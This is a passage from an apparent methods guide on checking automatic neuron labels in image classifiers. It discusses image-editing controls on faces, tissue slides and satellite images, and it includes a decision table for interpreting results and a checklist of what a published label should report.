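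Some concepts are much harder to remove from an image than others. Meissen and colleagues also used image generators to make contrasting pairs of images that differed in one feature. On faces, where the feature might be a pair of glasses, F1 was 67.2%, slightly higher than with random images. It was 60.5% on tissue slides and 65.2% on satellite images, both well below the results with random images. They point out that nobody can say what a satellite picture of open water should look like without the water. In the boat example, removing the water replaces most of the picture, while removing the boat is a small edit, so the 92% drop needs support from real photographs more than the 6% drop does.

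Even a clean result supports "water" only against the alternatives tested. The edit also removed a blue surface, reflections and a flat horizon. Photographs of muddy rivers, blue tarpaulins and wet streets would help to separate these features from water. The result also doesn't show whether the classifier uses the neuron. Testing that requires setting the neuron to zero and checking whether the output changes.

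### Deciding what to do with a label

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The label scores no higher than in the shuffled runs | There is no evidence for the name | List the neuron as not labelled, or try a larger probe set |
| The word is just as common in an untrained copy | The name probably stands for a colour or texture | Test plain patches of that colour or texture |
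| Encoders give unrelated names | At least one name is wrong or incomplete | Test both names with annotated or edited images |
| The name changes when only CLIP's images are disturbed | The labeller is unstable, or two words are nearly tied | Compare the scores of the top words |
| Activation survives removal of the named thing, and CLIP's score for the name stays high too | Labeller bias is the likely cause | Rename the neuron and test the new name |
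| Activation survives removal of the named thing, but CLIP's score drops | The probe set probably lacked counterexamples | Add such images and label again |
| Activation falls when either of two things is removed | The neuron needs both | Test a combined name, such as "boat on water" |
| Activation also falls after control edits | The editing tool affects the result | Use real photographs or another tool |
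| Activation falls only when the named thing is removed, and returns when it appears in new surroundings | The name is well supported | Publish it with the range of images tested |

Few people can run every control on thousands of neurons. Null runs and a second encoder take little enough work to use on a whole layer. Editing makes sense for the neurons that an audit's conclusion depends on, including any the labeller left unnamed.

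A published label should come with:

- the exact labeller, prompt template, concept list and probe set
- the rule that chose the word, including the number of top images and any threshold
- the word's score, the runners-up and the range of scores from shuffled runs
- the name that a different encoder or human annotations gave
- the neuron's activation with the concept present, with it absent, and with only its usual companions present
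- the number of neurons without a name, and the number of names that changed after a control
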